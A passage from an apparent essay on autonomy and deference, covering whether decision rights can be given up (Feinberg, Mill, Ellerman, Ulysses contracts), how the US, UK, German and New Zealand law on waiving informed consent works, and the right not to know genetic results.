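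But Garnett's argument gives little support to forcing decisions on someone who already defers. He points out that a person who wants someone else to rule her falls short of self-authorship either way, because either another person directs her life or she has to live in a way she never wanted. A surgeon who made the Deferential Wife choose her own operation would put her in the second position.

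## Whether the right to decide can be given up

The patient who lets the surgeon decide can still stop the operation on the morning it is due, and the Deferential Wife could refuse her husband tomorrow. It is easier to respect their wishes because they can change their minds. Philosophers disagree about whether a competent person can permanently give up the right to decide.

Suppose a woman who hates dealing with money lets a friend manage hers. He might do it for a day while she travels, for a year while she finishes a book, or for life, on terms she can never undo.

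### What a decision right is made of

In the early twentieth century the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld divided rights into four basic elements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights describes most familiar rights as ordered arrangements of these elements, like molecules. The woman's right to decide about her money contains all four. She has a privilege to spend it, which means only that she has no duty not to. She has a claim that other people leave it alone, which means they have a duty to do so. She has powers to change these privileges, claims and duties, for example by selling her car. She also has an immunity, which means her neighbours cannot change her rights over her money just by deciding to.

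Privileges and claims determine what people may and must do. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that powers belong to the rules about how people can change these permissions and duties. The woman exercises a power whenever she gives permission, releases her friend from a duty or appoints him as her manager. Using the right to decide is therefore easy to confuse with losing it, but they differ in which powers she has left afterwards.

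| What she does | What her friend gains | What happens to her own right |
|---|---|---|
| Consents to his borrowing £20 | Permission to take that £20 | She keeps her claim to the rest |
| Waives his duty to show her the March accounts | Freedom to skip March | She can still demand the April accounts |
| Delegates the management of her money | A power to make payments in her name, with a duty to act for her | She can overrule or dismiss him |
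| Alienates control of her money | That power for good | She can no longer overrule or dismiss him |

Whether she has given up a right depends on whether she can end the arrangement, not on how long it lasts. If her friend manages her money until one of them dies, but she can dismiss him at any time, she has lost no rights. She does lose a power, even if only for a day, if he manages her money for that day and she cannot dismiss him before midnight. The year's arrangement could be of either kind.

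### Waiving a right without losing it

Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, uses a similar distinction to explain inalienable rights. The American Declaration of Independence calls life an "unalienable" right, so an opponent of euthanasia could argue that a patient who asks to die is trying to give away something nobody can. Feinberg replies that the patient may be giving up her life without giving up her right to it.

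He illustrates this with other rights. A man who gives away everything he owns and lives by begging can still acquire property. He would lose the right itself only if he could formally renounce it and the state enforced his poverty. Another man locks himself in a room and throws away the key, and someone brings him food each morning at nine. If he changes his mind at ten, he has to wait 23 hours for the next delivery, but then he can leave. He could not leave if he had contracted to become a slave in return for a million dollars paid to his favourite cause.

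People usually think of a waiver as something they can withdraw at any time, like a living will. The man in the locked room has waived his liberty in a stronger sense, since he cannot get it back until the next morning. Feinberg also imagines a spring festival at which armed men enter a forest and may kill one another for an hour. He regards this as a short-term renunciation of the right to life, which differs from a permanent one only in degree. By the same reasoning, if the woman's friend could refuse to return control of her money until December, she would have alienated a little of her right.

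Some rights may be impossible to waive. Feinberg distinguishes discretionary rights, which people can choose whether to use, from mandatory rights, which they must use. Children, for example, have a right to go to school, but they also have to go. He finds the idea of a mandatory right demeaning when applied to adults. If autonomy were mandatory, a patient's right to decide about her treatment would be rather like a child's right to schooling.

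A right can be both discretionary and inalienable, and Feinberg thinks the American founders probably understood the right to life this way. A person with such a right can choose to waive it, but she cannot give up the discretion to make that choice. If the right to decide works this way, a patient who lets her surgeon choose today keeps the right to choose for herself tomorrow. So believing that the right is inalienable does not by itself give a doctor a reason to make her decide.

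The philosopher Terrance McConnell defines a right as inalienable if its holder's consent is not enough to justify someone else in infringing it. On this definition, an inalienable right to life would rule out voluntary euthanasia, which Feinberg's definition allows. An inalienable right to decide would likewise prevent a surgeon from relying on a patient's "you decide", even for one operation. Whether inalienability protects people who delegate or stops them from delegating therefore depends on which definition is used. Wolfe (2018), replying to Feinberg, argues that the founders' word "unalienable" counts decisively against euthanasia.

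Feinberg has doubts about inalienable rights in any sense. He describes a more extreme position, that people can give up any right if their choice is informed, well considered and uncoerced. The right to liberty would then be alienable in principle, but the state might still refuse every request to give it up permanently, because it may never have good enough evidence that the person is choosing voluntarily.

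### Mill's slavery contract

The most famous argument against irrevocable handovers is in *On Liberty*, where Mill defends the refusal of most civilised countries to recognise contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery. Sneddon (2001) quotes it at length in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*. Mill holds that respect for a man's liberty is the reason to leave his voluntary choices alone when they affect no one else. His choice of something is evidence that he finds it desirable, or at least endurable. But a man who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty in a single act, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. Once he cannot leave, his remaining a slave is no longer evidence that he can bear it. Mill concludes that respect for liberty does not require letting anyone be "free not to be free".

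Mill's point about evidence applies to the woman and her friend. Each month that she keeps him on is some sign that the arrangement suits her, but only while she can dismiss him.

Mill's conclusion about freedom is harder to limit to slavery. According to Sneddon, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin drew from it the principle that paternalism is justified only to preserve a wider range of freedom for the person concerned. Dworkin thought this also supported fluoridating the water supply and laws requiring seat belts and motorcycle helmets. Richard Doerflinger, an opponent of assisted suicide, argued that death ends a person's freedom even more completely than slavery does. By similar reasoning, a government could ban cigarettes, because people who die young make fewer choices. Fuchs (2001), in *Autonomy, slavery, and Mill's critique of paternalism*, notes that critics have accused Mill of inconsistency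 for opposing paternalism in general while endorsing many examples of it.

Sneddon thinks Dworkin and Doerflinger treat freedom as an end, when it matters because it serves autonomy. He distinguishes "shallow" autonomy, which is making autonomous choices, from "deep" autonomy, which is ruling one's own life. When the two conflict, he thinks others may limit a person's choices to protect her self-rule. This view helps explain why slavery is worse than driving without a seat belt, since the careless driver still runs his own life. But it would persuade few people who want to obey, such as the monk who never aimed to rule his own life. It also requires someone else to judge when a person's choices threaten her self-rule.

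A more basic objection is that the freedom belongs to the person giving it up. *On Liberty* itself calls the individual sovereign over himself. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* says that, on Feinberg's own conception of personal sovereignty, a person may waive or transfer almost all of her autonomy rights. A country that voted to merge with its neighbour would use its sovereignty to end it, and a foreign army that prevented the merger would hardly respect that sovereignty. Darwall likewise argues that autonomy is not only a quantity to increase. If people have a claim to autonomy, nobody may violate one person's claim merely to prevent a similar violation of another's. It seems doubtful, then, that others may override the woman's choice today just because she would have more choices later.

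Mill's phrase about being free not to be free supplied the title of an article on the slavery contract, Archard (1990), *Freedom Not to be Free*. Mill claimed only that the principle of freedom does not "require" allowing such a sale, and much depends on how one reads that word. Mill was defending a rule that made the contract void, not criminal. Under that rule, a person may still spend a lifetime obeying someone else, but the law will not hold him to it if he changes his mind. To enforce the contract, officials would have to catch servants who ran away and perhaps punish anyone who helped them. A state could refuse to do that without claiming to know what is good for the servant.

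This narrower argument avoids much of the paternalism, but it still prevents people from making some agreements they want to make. Someone who wanted to sell a lifetime of obedience for ten million pounds and give the money to medical research would find no buyer, because she could leave the next day. Mill's critics ask whether she should be able to make that bargain, and his remarks about evidence do not settle the question.

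### Nozick, Ellerman and what a person can transfer

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick accepted the bargain, writing in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that he believed a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. According to a 1994 article in the libertarian periodical *Formulations*, he also considered such contracts enforceable, but libertarians are divided on the matter. Nozick's position is at least consistent. If the woman may permanently give her friend all her money, it is not obvious why she may not give him permanent control of it, or of her labour.

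In *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery*, Ellerman (2024) reports that Nozick later accepted that some rights should be inalienable but never developed a theory of them. Ellerman offers such a theory, first showing that many writers thought slaves differed from hired workers mainly in how long they served. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone said that lifelong service was the same subjection that an apprentice accepts for seven years. James Mill, John Stuart Mill's father, wrote that a slave owner buys all of a man's labour at once, while an employer buys it by the day or the year. If they were right, anyone who accepts temporary service will find it hard to explain what is wrong with lifelong service.

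Ellerman argues that a person cannot in fact transfer her responsible agency. His argument does not depend on the contract's length or assume that every would-be slave is confused or under pressure. A man hired to commit a crime can obey his employer, but he cannot turn himself into a tool, and the law holds both of them responsible. A contract that gives a responsible person the legal status of a thing therefore contradicts the facts, and Ellerman thinks this makes it void even if she signed it willingly.

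Two of Ellerman's examples come from old laws. American judges before the Civil War treated slaves as things in civil matters but as persons when they committed crimes. Under coverture, an English rule that absorbed a wife's legal identity into her husband's, an adult woman lost most of her civil rights when she married, although marriage had not made her less competent. Ellerman can imagine a real transfer of agency only in science fiction, if someone took over another person's body through a computer in that person's brain.

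He traces this argument to the Reformation, when Martin Luther wrote that nobody could believe or disbelieve for him. Someone who believes whatever her priest tells her has still decided for herself to believe him. In the eighteenth century the Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson drew a wider distinction. He thought people can effectively transfer their goods and labour, but can't change their sincere judgements just because someone else wants them to.

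Hutcheson's distinction limits what Ellerman can prove about the woman's money. Her friend can manage it, so she can give him control without making a false claim about herself. She can't give him responsibility for her own acts. If he tells her to sign a fraudulent tax return and she does, she has still committed fraud. Ellerman's argument would defeat a contract that declared her incompetent for life, but it has less force against one that only took away her access to her savings permanently.

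The operation is a harder case, because a patient cannot separate herself from her body as she can from her savings. If the surgeon chooses for her, he is responsible for his choice and she is responsible for appointing him, so the arrangement involves no falsehood. But if she signed a paper saying that her later refusals would not count, the hospital would be treating her as unable to refuse when she still could. Ellerman makes the same distinction in politics, between people surrendering the right to govern themselves and delegating it to officials they can recall.

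A critic could reply that people can be responsible and bound at the same time. Garnett's soldier is responsible for any crimes she commits under orders, and still cannot leave the army. Under a servitude contract, the servant might likewise be recognised as a person and held only to a very long promise. Ellerman's argument also counts against ordinary employment, in which workers follow orders for pay, and he has written a book in favour of replacing employment with workplace democracy. Most people who accept employment but not slavery would probably point out that an employee can resign.

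### A duty to keep judging

In *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), Robert Paul Wolff argued that people are responsible for what they do because they can reason about it, and that they therefore have a duty to decide for themselves what they ought to do. In his view, an autonomous person may do what someone else tells him, but not just because he was told to. Wolff concluded that no state has legitimate authority over autonomous citizens. He recognised that people often give up their judgement on only one subject, as when a patient lets a doctor decide her treatment, but he thought that even then they gave up part of their autonomy.

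If Wolff is right, people have a reason to decide, whether or not they want to. The woman would fail in her duty on the first day if she paid a bill simply because her friend said so. But someone who thinks carefully for herself may conclude that another person is the better judge. As Raz observed, she uses her own judgement in choosing whom to follow. Wolff could allow her to follow an expert whose reasons she had checked, but people need experts mostly when they cannot check the reasons themselves.

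Kuflik, in *Computers in control*, offers a more moderate version. He thinks autonomous people can reasonably defer to greater expertise, human or computer, but cannot reasonably give up "background-oversight". They must be prepared to check from time to time that the expert is doing what they authorised, and to withdraw the authority if necessary. If the woman hands over her money for a day, she hardly needs to check anything, but over a year she ought to look at some statements. If she had handed it over irrevocably for life, she could still read every statement but couldn't act on what she found.

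Kuflik's condition fits how sensible people use accountants and doctors. It suits someone who delegates because she is exhausted or afraid less well, since supervising an expert is also work. The condition concerns what people can reasonably do, and a foolish delegation may still be valid. Showing that nobody can validly give up oversight would require a further argument, such as Mill's worry about evidence or Ellerman's claim about agency.

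### Ulysses contracts

If people must always be able to take a decision back, they cannot protect themselves against their own later changes of mind. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Psychiatrists and philosophers call an advance instruction to overrule one's own later refusal a Ulysses contract. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder might ask her doctors, while she is well, to admit her to hospital during her next manic episode even if she objects.

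Suppose the woman with the friend has such episodes and has twice given away her savings during one. She tells him to keep control of her bank account the next time, whatever she says. If she is no longer competent when she demands the money, only her earlier instruction is a competent decision. Her friend has to act on somebody's view of what she wants, and the view she formed when she was well is a better guide than a stranger's guess. Following her instruction also protects the commitments she cares about most, which Enoch calls non-alienation.

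The case is much harder if she is competent when she changes her mind. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals with age, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. Years later he asks her to revoke it because he now disagrees with his younger self, though he is neither ill nor confused.

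His wife may feel that she owes her promise to the young man she married. But if the older man has full authority over his own affairs, it is difficult to see why a promise made to him should still bind her after he releases her from it. The young man might answer that he was using his own authority when he planned for the future. People who buy annuities also tie up money they may want later. The nobleman's case is more troubling because the younger man wanted to defeat the older man's considered judgement, not just make it harder to act on.

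These contracts count against a rule that every handover must be revocable at any instant. The woman can keep real control over her affairs if she can cancel the instruction whenever she is well, even though she cannot cancel it during an episode. But somebody has to decide which of her refusals count. If her friend decides alone, he could call her manic whenever she complained about his management. She would be safer if an independent doctor had to confirm that she was ill, and if her friend had to release the money after a fixed delay when the doctor found her competent. It would also help if the contract expired after a year unless she renewed it. Renewals would restore some of the evidence that Mill thought slavery destroyed, because each one would show that the arrangement still suited her.

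### Which handovers are acceptable

The least disputed limit comes from other people's claims. The woman can release her friend only from duties he owes to her. If some of the money belongs to her children, she cannot waive their claim to it. Feinberg thinks most people's freedom to dispose of their own lives also ends where others depend on them. It is less clear how far weaker interests count. The breast cancer patient's disabled brother would suffer if the surgeon chose weeks of daily travel, but that hardly gives him a veto over whether she delegates the decision.

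Nearly everyone in this debate also agrees that a person must know what she is handing over and do so voluntarily, but they disagree about how much she has to know. A delegate is useful partly because he will handle details she has never looked at, so she can't be expected to foresee each decision. For a day's errands, it may be enough to know that her friend is honest. To give him control of her money irrevocably for life, she has to predict what he will be like in thirty years, and perhaps nobody can know that well enough.

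The scope of a handover matters because a broad one can leave a person with too few decisions of her own to protect herself. Someone whose friend controls her household budget can still earn more money or move in with her sister. Mill's slave has no such options, because he has given up all his future decisions at once. Wolff would object even to a narrow handover. Those who would allow one have to decide how broad is too broad, and the arguments about slavery are little help with handovers less complete than slavery.

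How long an arrangement lasts seems to matter mainly because it affects the other conditions. A lifelong arrangement can be harmless if the woman can end it whenever she likes. Even a brief one can be final, since the surgeon's patient cannot revoke anything for the few hours she is under anaesthetic, but few people would object to that. A promise that cannot be broken becomes riskier the longer it lasts, because people's circumstances and values change over the years.

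Revocability is the most contested condition. Nozick's position and the extreme view that Feinberg describes both reject it, because they allow competent adults to bind themselves permanently. Kuflik makes readiness to revoke part of reasonable deference, and Ellerman relies on revocability in describing officials who can be recalled. Mill gives perhaps the best reason to require it in most cases: other people can learn whether a handover still suits someone only if she can end it. This leaves open whether someone could rationally give up the power to change her mind, but it puts the burden of justification on anyone who wants to enforce that choice against her.

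A formal power of recall may also be of little use in practice. After twenty years, the woman may no longer know where her money is or how to read a statement, and her friend may be the only person who could explain her finances to her. She could dismiss him, but she would have to learn to manage her money again or find someone else to trust with it. People who rely on AI systems may face a similar problem.

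## How the law lets patients waive informed consent

A patient who waives informed consent gives up much less than the woman who hands over her money for life, because the waiver covers one treatment and the patient can usually withdraw it until the treatment starts. The law separates the doctor's duty to explain a treatment from the duty to ask for the patient's agreement. Courts and regulators in several countries let patients waive the explanation, with conditions, but are much more reluctant to let them waive the decision.

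### Explaining and asking

American courts separated the two duties in cases such as the California Supreme Court's *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972). Ralph Cobbs had an ulcer, and his surgeon explained the operation but not its risks. Cobbs began to bleed internally soon after he went home, and the surgeon had to remove his spleen. About 5% of operations like his injure the spleen badly enough to require a second operation. Cobbs then developed a new ulcer, lost half his stomach in a third operation and bled again when a stitch dissolved too soon. All of these were known risks of the original surgery. The medical experts agreed that the surgeon had operated competently, so Cobbs's best argument was that nobody had warned him.

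The court ordered a new trial and set out what a doctor must disclose. He has to describe the available treatments and their dangers, including any known risk of death or serious injury in a complicated procedure. He does not have to teach the patient medicine or list the remote risks of a blood test. The court reasoned that doctors are experts on how likely a complication is, but not on how a particular patient should weigh it against her hopes and fears.

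Failing to get consent and failing to disclose risks are also different legal wrongs. According to the court, a surgeon who performs an operation the patient never agreed to commits battery, an unlawful touching. A surgeon who performs the agreed operation without mentioning a risk had permission, but may be negligent. To win a negligence claim, the patient must also show that a prudent person who knew the risks would have refused.

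This is why a patient who waives information must usually still agree to the treatment. By declining to hear the risks, she gives up a possible complaint that the doctor never described them, but she does not give him permission to operate. Her permission must be for a particular procedure, so she needs at least a rough idea of what he will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists usually disapprove of "carte blanche" consent to whatever the physician thinks appropriate.

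### American and British rules

The court in *Cobbs* dealt with waiver in one sentence, stating that a doctor need not disclose risks to a patient who asks him not to. But once a patient produces evidence that the doctor did not disclose a risk, the doctor must produce evidence of a justification. A doctor who relies on a waiver therefore needs evidence that the patient made one.

New York has put the exception into a statute, the New York State Senate's *Limitation of medical, dental or podiatric malpractice action* (2014). A doctor accused of explaining too little has a defence if the patient assured him that she would have the treatment whatever the risk, or that she did not want the information she had a right to.

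Trusting the doctor does not count as either assurance. *The "Lack of Informed Consent" Cause of Action in This Medical Malpractice* (Freeman, 2021) summarises *Mirshah v Obedian*, a New York appeal about a man whose surgeon had implanted devices in his back. The man testified that he had let the surgeon decide whether to operate and which procedure to use. The surgeon had explained why he preferred the implants to another operation, but he did not testify that he had offered to explain their risks or that the patient had declined to hear them. The appeal court allowed the claim to go ahead. If the surgeon in the breast cancer case practised in New York and had skipped the explanation, he would not be protected by the patient's having told him "you decide".

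In Britain, the leading case is the Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery was diabetic and faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention the risk because she believed that most women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean, and that a caesarean was not in their interests. The baby was born with severe disabilities, and the court found for the mother. It held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would.

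The judges considered the objection that some patients would rather trust their doctors than hear everything that might go wrong. They answered that a doctor need not discuss risks with someone who "makes it clear that she would prefer not to discuss the matter". The doctor has to judge whether she really feels this way, but that judgment doesn't depend on medical expertise, so he cannot defend himself just by showing that other doctors would have stayed silent.

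Mrs Montgomery had not declined to hear anything, so these remarks did not decide her case, and the judges had no reason to define the limits of a waiver. They also wanted to move the law from treating patients as people who place themselves in their doctors' hands to treating them as adults who accept responsibility for risks. A patient who refuses to hear the risks can match the second description if she accepts responsibility for not knowing them, but she matches it less well if she wants the doctor to take responsibility for everything.

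*Decision making and consent*, guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, took effect in November 2020 and was last updated in December 2024. Under this guidance, if a patient asks her doctor to decide for her, he should explain that nobody else can decide for an adult who has capacity. He should also explain that she needs some basic information before he can treat her, usually what the options are and what they aim to achieve. If she has already picked an option and does not want the details, he should still tell her whether it is invasive, how much it might hurt, how to prepare for it and whether it carries any risk of serious harm.

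Some patients will refuse even this. The doctor must then judge whether their consent is valid. The GMC considers this more likely if the treatment is well established for the condition and there is reason to think the patient wants treatment rather than no action. It suggests that the doctor consider asking a supervisor, a professional association or the body that insures the doctor for advice. The guidance therefore allows a doctor to treat a patient who knows very little, but only with the patient's consent.

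In practice, when a patient asks a British surgeon to decide for her, he has to recommend an operation for her to accept, so that she defers to his advice instead of delegating the decision. The extra step is little trouble for her, and she learns which operation she is having while she can still object. She might prefer to agree to two operations in advance and let him choose between them on the day. A claim of battery would then look weak, because she would have permitted whichever one he performed, but he would be making the decision that the GMC reserves for her.

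### Germany and New Zealand

German law sets out the duty to explain in more detail and requires a clearer waiver. Uniklinik Freiburg's *Provision of information before treatment measures* (2022) translates the relevant part of the German Civil Code, which requires the doctor to explain the nature, extent, expected consequences and risks of the treatment, and how necessary, urgent, suitable and likely to succeed it is. Under the Code's text on umwelt-online, consent is valid only if the doctor has given this explanation. A patient can withdraw her consent at any time, informally and without giving reasons.

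In Germany, a patient may release the doctor from explaining a treatment, but only expressly. *The right to information and informed consent*, a page on the government's health portal, tells patients about this right and says the doctor will probably ask them to confirm the waiver in writing. A patient who looks at the floor or says "you're the expert" has probably not waived the explanation. The doctor also may not hand her a consent form to sign without a conversation.

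New Zealand's Code of patients' rights came out of an inquiry that began in 1987 into allegations that a doctor at a women's hospital had studied women with cervical abnormalities without their knowledge and without properly treating them. *Resolving the Uncertainty Following Harman v Director of Proceedings* (Crombie, 2020) explains that the Code forbids treatment without informed consent unless the Code itself, a statute or the common law (the law that judges develop through their decisions) provides otherwise. The Code does not mention waivers, so a patient's power to decline information depends largely on whether judges have recognised it.

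In 2009, the High Court had a chance to settle this in *Harman v Director of Proceedings*. A woman had consulted Mr Harman, a cosmetic surgeon, about a breast reduction, and they also discussed a tummy tuck and liposuction on her upper arms. He described some risks of the breast operation. When he started to explain where he would cut for the tummy tuck, she said she did not want the "gory details", and he did not press her. He performed all three procedures together. She developed infections, lost a nipple and had permanent scars. A disciplinary tribunal found that he should have pressed her and had not adequately explained the risks, including the extra risk of combining the procedures.

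On appeal, Justice Wild held that a doctor must enable a patient to understand the information but need not ensure that she does. He called the law on waiver uncertain. Canadian and Australian judges had remarked in earlier cases that patients may decline to hear about risks. But two medical experts had testified that they would not have operated on this woman unless she had listened to a reasonably detailed explanation. Wild thought most authorities favoured insisting that the patient listen, at least before major surgery with high risks.

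Crombie argues that Wild should have recognised a waiver under his own standard, because a doctor who offers an explanation has enabled the patient to understand even if she turns it down. The legal scholar Peter Skegg, whom Crombie cites, also supports waivers but thinks this was a poor case for testing them, because a woman who does not want to hear about incisions has hardly refused to hear about infection. Skegg seems right, which means Harman could have lost even if the court had fully accepted waivers.

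New Zealand's High Court had declined to confirm that a waiver of informed consent was lawful, but the country's Medical Council told doctors how to handle one in a 2019 statement. When a patient declines information, doctors must record her decision, explore and record her reasons, and tell her that she can change her mind.

### What makes a waiver valid

Legal scholars such as Alan Meisel, who wrote about the exceptions to informed consent, hold that a patient can waive it only if she knows that she has a right to the information and to make the choice, that there is a decision to make, and that the doctor would explain it if she let him. She must also waive the right voluntarily and be free to change her mind.

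Under these conditions, a patient's ignorance does not count as a waiver. An elderly man who thinks doctors make all such decisions may say "whatever you think best" without knowing he has a choice. Another patient may believe surgery is the only treatment and so see nothing to discuss. The man in *Mirshah* may have trusted his surgeon completely, but there was no evidence that he had declined an explanation.

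It is harder to tell whether a waiver is voluntary. The GMC warns doctors that pressure can come from partners, relatives, employers or insurers, or from patients' beliefs about what society expects of them. It advises giving patients more time and a chance to talk alone. Pressure can also come from the doctor. Many of the patients Adams and colleagues surveyed feared that disagreeing would make them seem difficult. A patient with that fear might decline an explanation because the surgeon keeps looking at the clock.

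Mistakes about the other conditions are less serious if the patient can withdraw the waiver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds waivers fairly easy to accept when the patient can ask for the explanation or take back the decision at any time. It suggests that patients may be able to waive many rights to disclosure, but that perhaps nobody can waive the right to revoke consent to a bodily intrusion. A surgeon could therefore honour a woman's request not to hear the death rate, but not her request to ignore her if she later tells him to stop.

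### How much a patient must know to decline knowledge

Requiring a patient to understand the risks before she could refuse to hear them would make refusal impossible. But if she needed to know nothing at all, she might refuse because she thought the risks were only bruises and headaches, when they included paralysis.

In *Truman v Thomas* (1980), the California Supreme Court considered whether a doctor should have told Mrs Truman, who died of cervical cancer, what could happen if she went without a Pap smear and a cancer developed undetected. The court extended the duty of disclosure to cover the risks of refusing a test. A patient who turns down an explanation, like one who turns down a test, may know what she is refusing without knowing why it matters. But while a doctor can explain the danger of skipping a smear without performing one, he can't fully explain what a patient risks by not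 hearing the dangers of an operation without telling her those dangers.

A doctor can avoid most of this problem by describing the kind of information he has without giving the details. He might tell the patient that the operation carries a small chance of serious and permanent harm, and offer either to explain what the harm is and how likely it is or to leave it there. She then knows roughly what she is refusing. The GMC's list of basic information similarly includes whether there is any risk of serious harm.

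For some patients, even this is too much. A frightened patient may be able to cope with knowing the probability of paralysis but not with a warning of some unspecified disaster, and another may not want to know that there is any danger at all. Skegg accepts that a doctor can usually respect a clear refusal, but thinks it would sometimes be reasonable to inform an unwilling patient, such as before a back operation that could cause paralysis. The British judge Lord Scarman was more permissive. He thought that a patient who declines an explanation still consents freely, though without being informed.

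How much she needs to know should also depend on whether the information could change her decision. If there is only one effective treatment and she would accept it whatever the risks, she loses little by not hearing them. The breast cancer patient stands to lose more, because the details of recovery, radiotherapy and appearance are nearly all that separates her two operations. (Genetic test results add the complication that they may matter to her relatives too.)

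### One waiver from start to finish

Suppose the woman with breast cancer is in an English hospital. Before her surgeon has explained anything, she tells him that she doesn't want to know and that he should decide.

He should not yet treat this as a waiver, because he doesn't know whether she is refusing the survival figures, the description of the surgery or the whole conversation. He asks, and she says her sister had the same disease and hearing about operations makes her feel sick. If he had written "patient declined information" at this point, he would have made roughly Harman's mistake, treating her dislike of surgical detail as a refusal to hear about risks.

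He then tells her that he is not allowed to decide for her but can make a recommendation. He briefly describes the two operations and says that her chance of survival is the same with either. This takes a minute, and without it the waiver would probably be invalid, because she would not know she had a choice. He also tells her that both operations carry some risk of serious harm and offers to go through the risks now, on another day or in writing, but she declines all three offers.

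Her husband has been answering some of the questions for her, so the surgeon asks to speak to her alone. If she says that her husband told her not to make a fuss, her refusal may not be voluntary, and the surgeon should offer the explanation again. If she instead repeats what she said about her sister, the surgeon asks what matters to her at home, and she mentions her disabled brother. If he had taken her first words literally, he would not have told her about the daily trips to radiotherapy. She would not have thought of them as one of the details she was refusing, yet they are the most important difference between the operations for her.

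He recommends removing the breast, because this would probably spare her the weeks of travel, and asks whether she agrees. She says yes. She has waived a good deal of information, but she has still made the decision by accepting his advice. If he had gone ahead after hearing only "you decide," he would have had no clear permission for this operation.

His note should be detailed enough for a stranger to reconstruct the conversation. It could record that she knew of both operations and of some risk of serious harm, that he offered to explain the risks and she declined, and that she gave her sister's illness as the reason. It should also record that they spoke alone, which operation he recommended and why, that she agreed to it, and that she knows she can still ask for the information she declined or change her mind. A note reading "risks discussed, patient happy to proceed" would be false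 and useless to a colleague who took over the case.

The waiver could still stop applying later. If a new scan shows that the tumour has spread and she needs a different operation, her refusal to hear about the first operation does not cover the new one, and he has to ask her again. If she asks on the morning of the operation whether she could die, he must answer honestly, because the GMC requires doctors to answer patients' questions and her question withdraws that part of the waiver.

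### Abuse and the cost of refusing waivers

A strong objection to medical waivers is that the doctor has an interest in finding that the patient waived her rights. Explaining takes time, and a patient who knows the risks may refuse or choose something else. The doctor also judges whether there was a waiver and writes the record that a court would later read. If waivers were easy to obtain, a doctor who wanted to steer patients, as Mrs Montgomery's obstetrician did, could encourage them to say they would rather not know.

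The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument that informed consent protects patients from domination, meaning another person's arbitrary control. On this view, domination is intolerable even if the patient has freely waived her protection. But the entry adds that some health systems may already supervise doctors closely enough to prevent such control. Where they do, this argument gives a hospital little reason to reject a sincere waiver.

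Refusing to recognise waivers would also override the patient's wishes. In the Australian case *F v R*, Chief Justice King said that a doctor does not have to "inflict" unwanted information on patients, many of whom are prepared to leave all decisions to their doctors. Skegg similarly argues that New Zealand's Parliament set up the Code to protect patients' rights, not to take away their existing right to decline information. If waivers had no legal effect, a cautious surgeon would have to recite the risks over the patient's protests or refuse to operate, and a woman with cancer could lose her treatment because she did not want to hear about possible complications.

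This reply is more convincing for information than for the decision itself. Making a frightened woman listen to an explanation may distress her a good deal and achieve little, since nobody can make her take it in. Asking her to consent to a named operation takes a few seconds and prevents the worst abuse, a surgeon doing something she never agreed to. The British position, which lets her decline most of the explanation but still requires her consent, therefore seems a sensible compromise, though it will disappoint patients who want no part in the decision.

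It therefore matters how doctors obtain the waiver. The judges in *Montgomery* warned that doctors do not fulfil their duty by routinely demanding a signature on a consent form, and the same applies to a signature on a waiver. If a hospital added a box marked "I do not wish to know the risks" to its standard form, many patients would probably tick it along with the others.

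## The right not to know

Some patients decline to hear the risks of a planned operation, but other people refuse information about their own bodies when nobody is planning to treat them. The usual example is Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that affects movement, thinking and mental health and greatly shortens life. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a genetic test can show whether they have while they are still healthy. *In the family* (2021) reported that there was then no established treatment that changed the course of the disease, and that people could prevent it only through their choices about having children.

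Davies and Savulescu (2020), in *The Right Not to Know*, think that a healthy man of thirty who learns that his mother has Huntington's could have good reasons not to find out whether he has the gene. Knowing that his risk is 50% already lets him prepare to some extent, for example by spending more while he is young. Certainty could take away his hope, and might lead him to give up having children he very much wants. Other people want to choose when they hear bad news, or to hear it from their family. Some are in danger from how others will react, and Davies and Savulescu cite a study of women who were assaulted or driven to suicide after others discovered that they had HIV.

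The man can avoid the result by refusing the test, which requires only the ordinary right to refuse a medical procedure. The right not to know matters once somebody else has the information, perhaps because he gave blood for a research study and the laboratory found the gene. It is a right not to be told, which Davies and Savulescu think he holds against his doctors and the researchers studying him, but not against everyone. His mother did not violate it by telling him about her own diagnosis, although he also learned his own risk from it.

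### The Oviedo Convention and the UNESCO declaration

Two international documents recognise the right. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), usually called the Oviedo Convention, binds the countries that ratify it. Article 10 gives people a right to know any information collected about their health, but adds that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed". UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) covers only genetics and is a moral commitment for states. Under Article 5(c), others should respect each person's right to decide whether to learn the results of a genetic examination and their consequences.

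The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the convention states that a patient who does not want to know some fact about his health can still give valid consent to treatment. For instance, he may agree to have a cyst removed without wishing to know what kind it is.

The convention allows two kinds of exception. Article 10 lets national law restrict the right in exceptional cases for the patient's good. The *Explanatory Report* gives the example of a person who is predisposed to a disease and can take preventive measures only if someone tells him. Article 26 allows restrictions that are prescribed by law and necessary to protect public safety, public health or other people's rights, or to prevent crime. This could cover a patient with a disease he might pass on. In both cases, the convention leaves each country to decide how to weigh the interests. UNESCO's declaration lets the law limit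 consent and confidentiality for compelling reasons, but has no separate exception for the right not to be informed.

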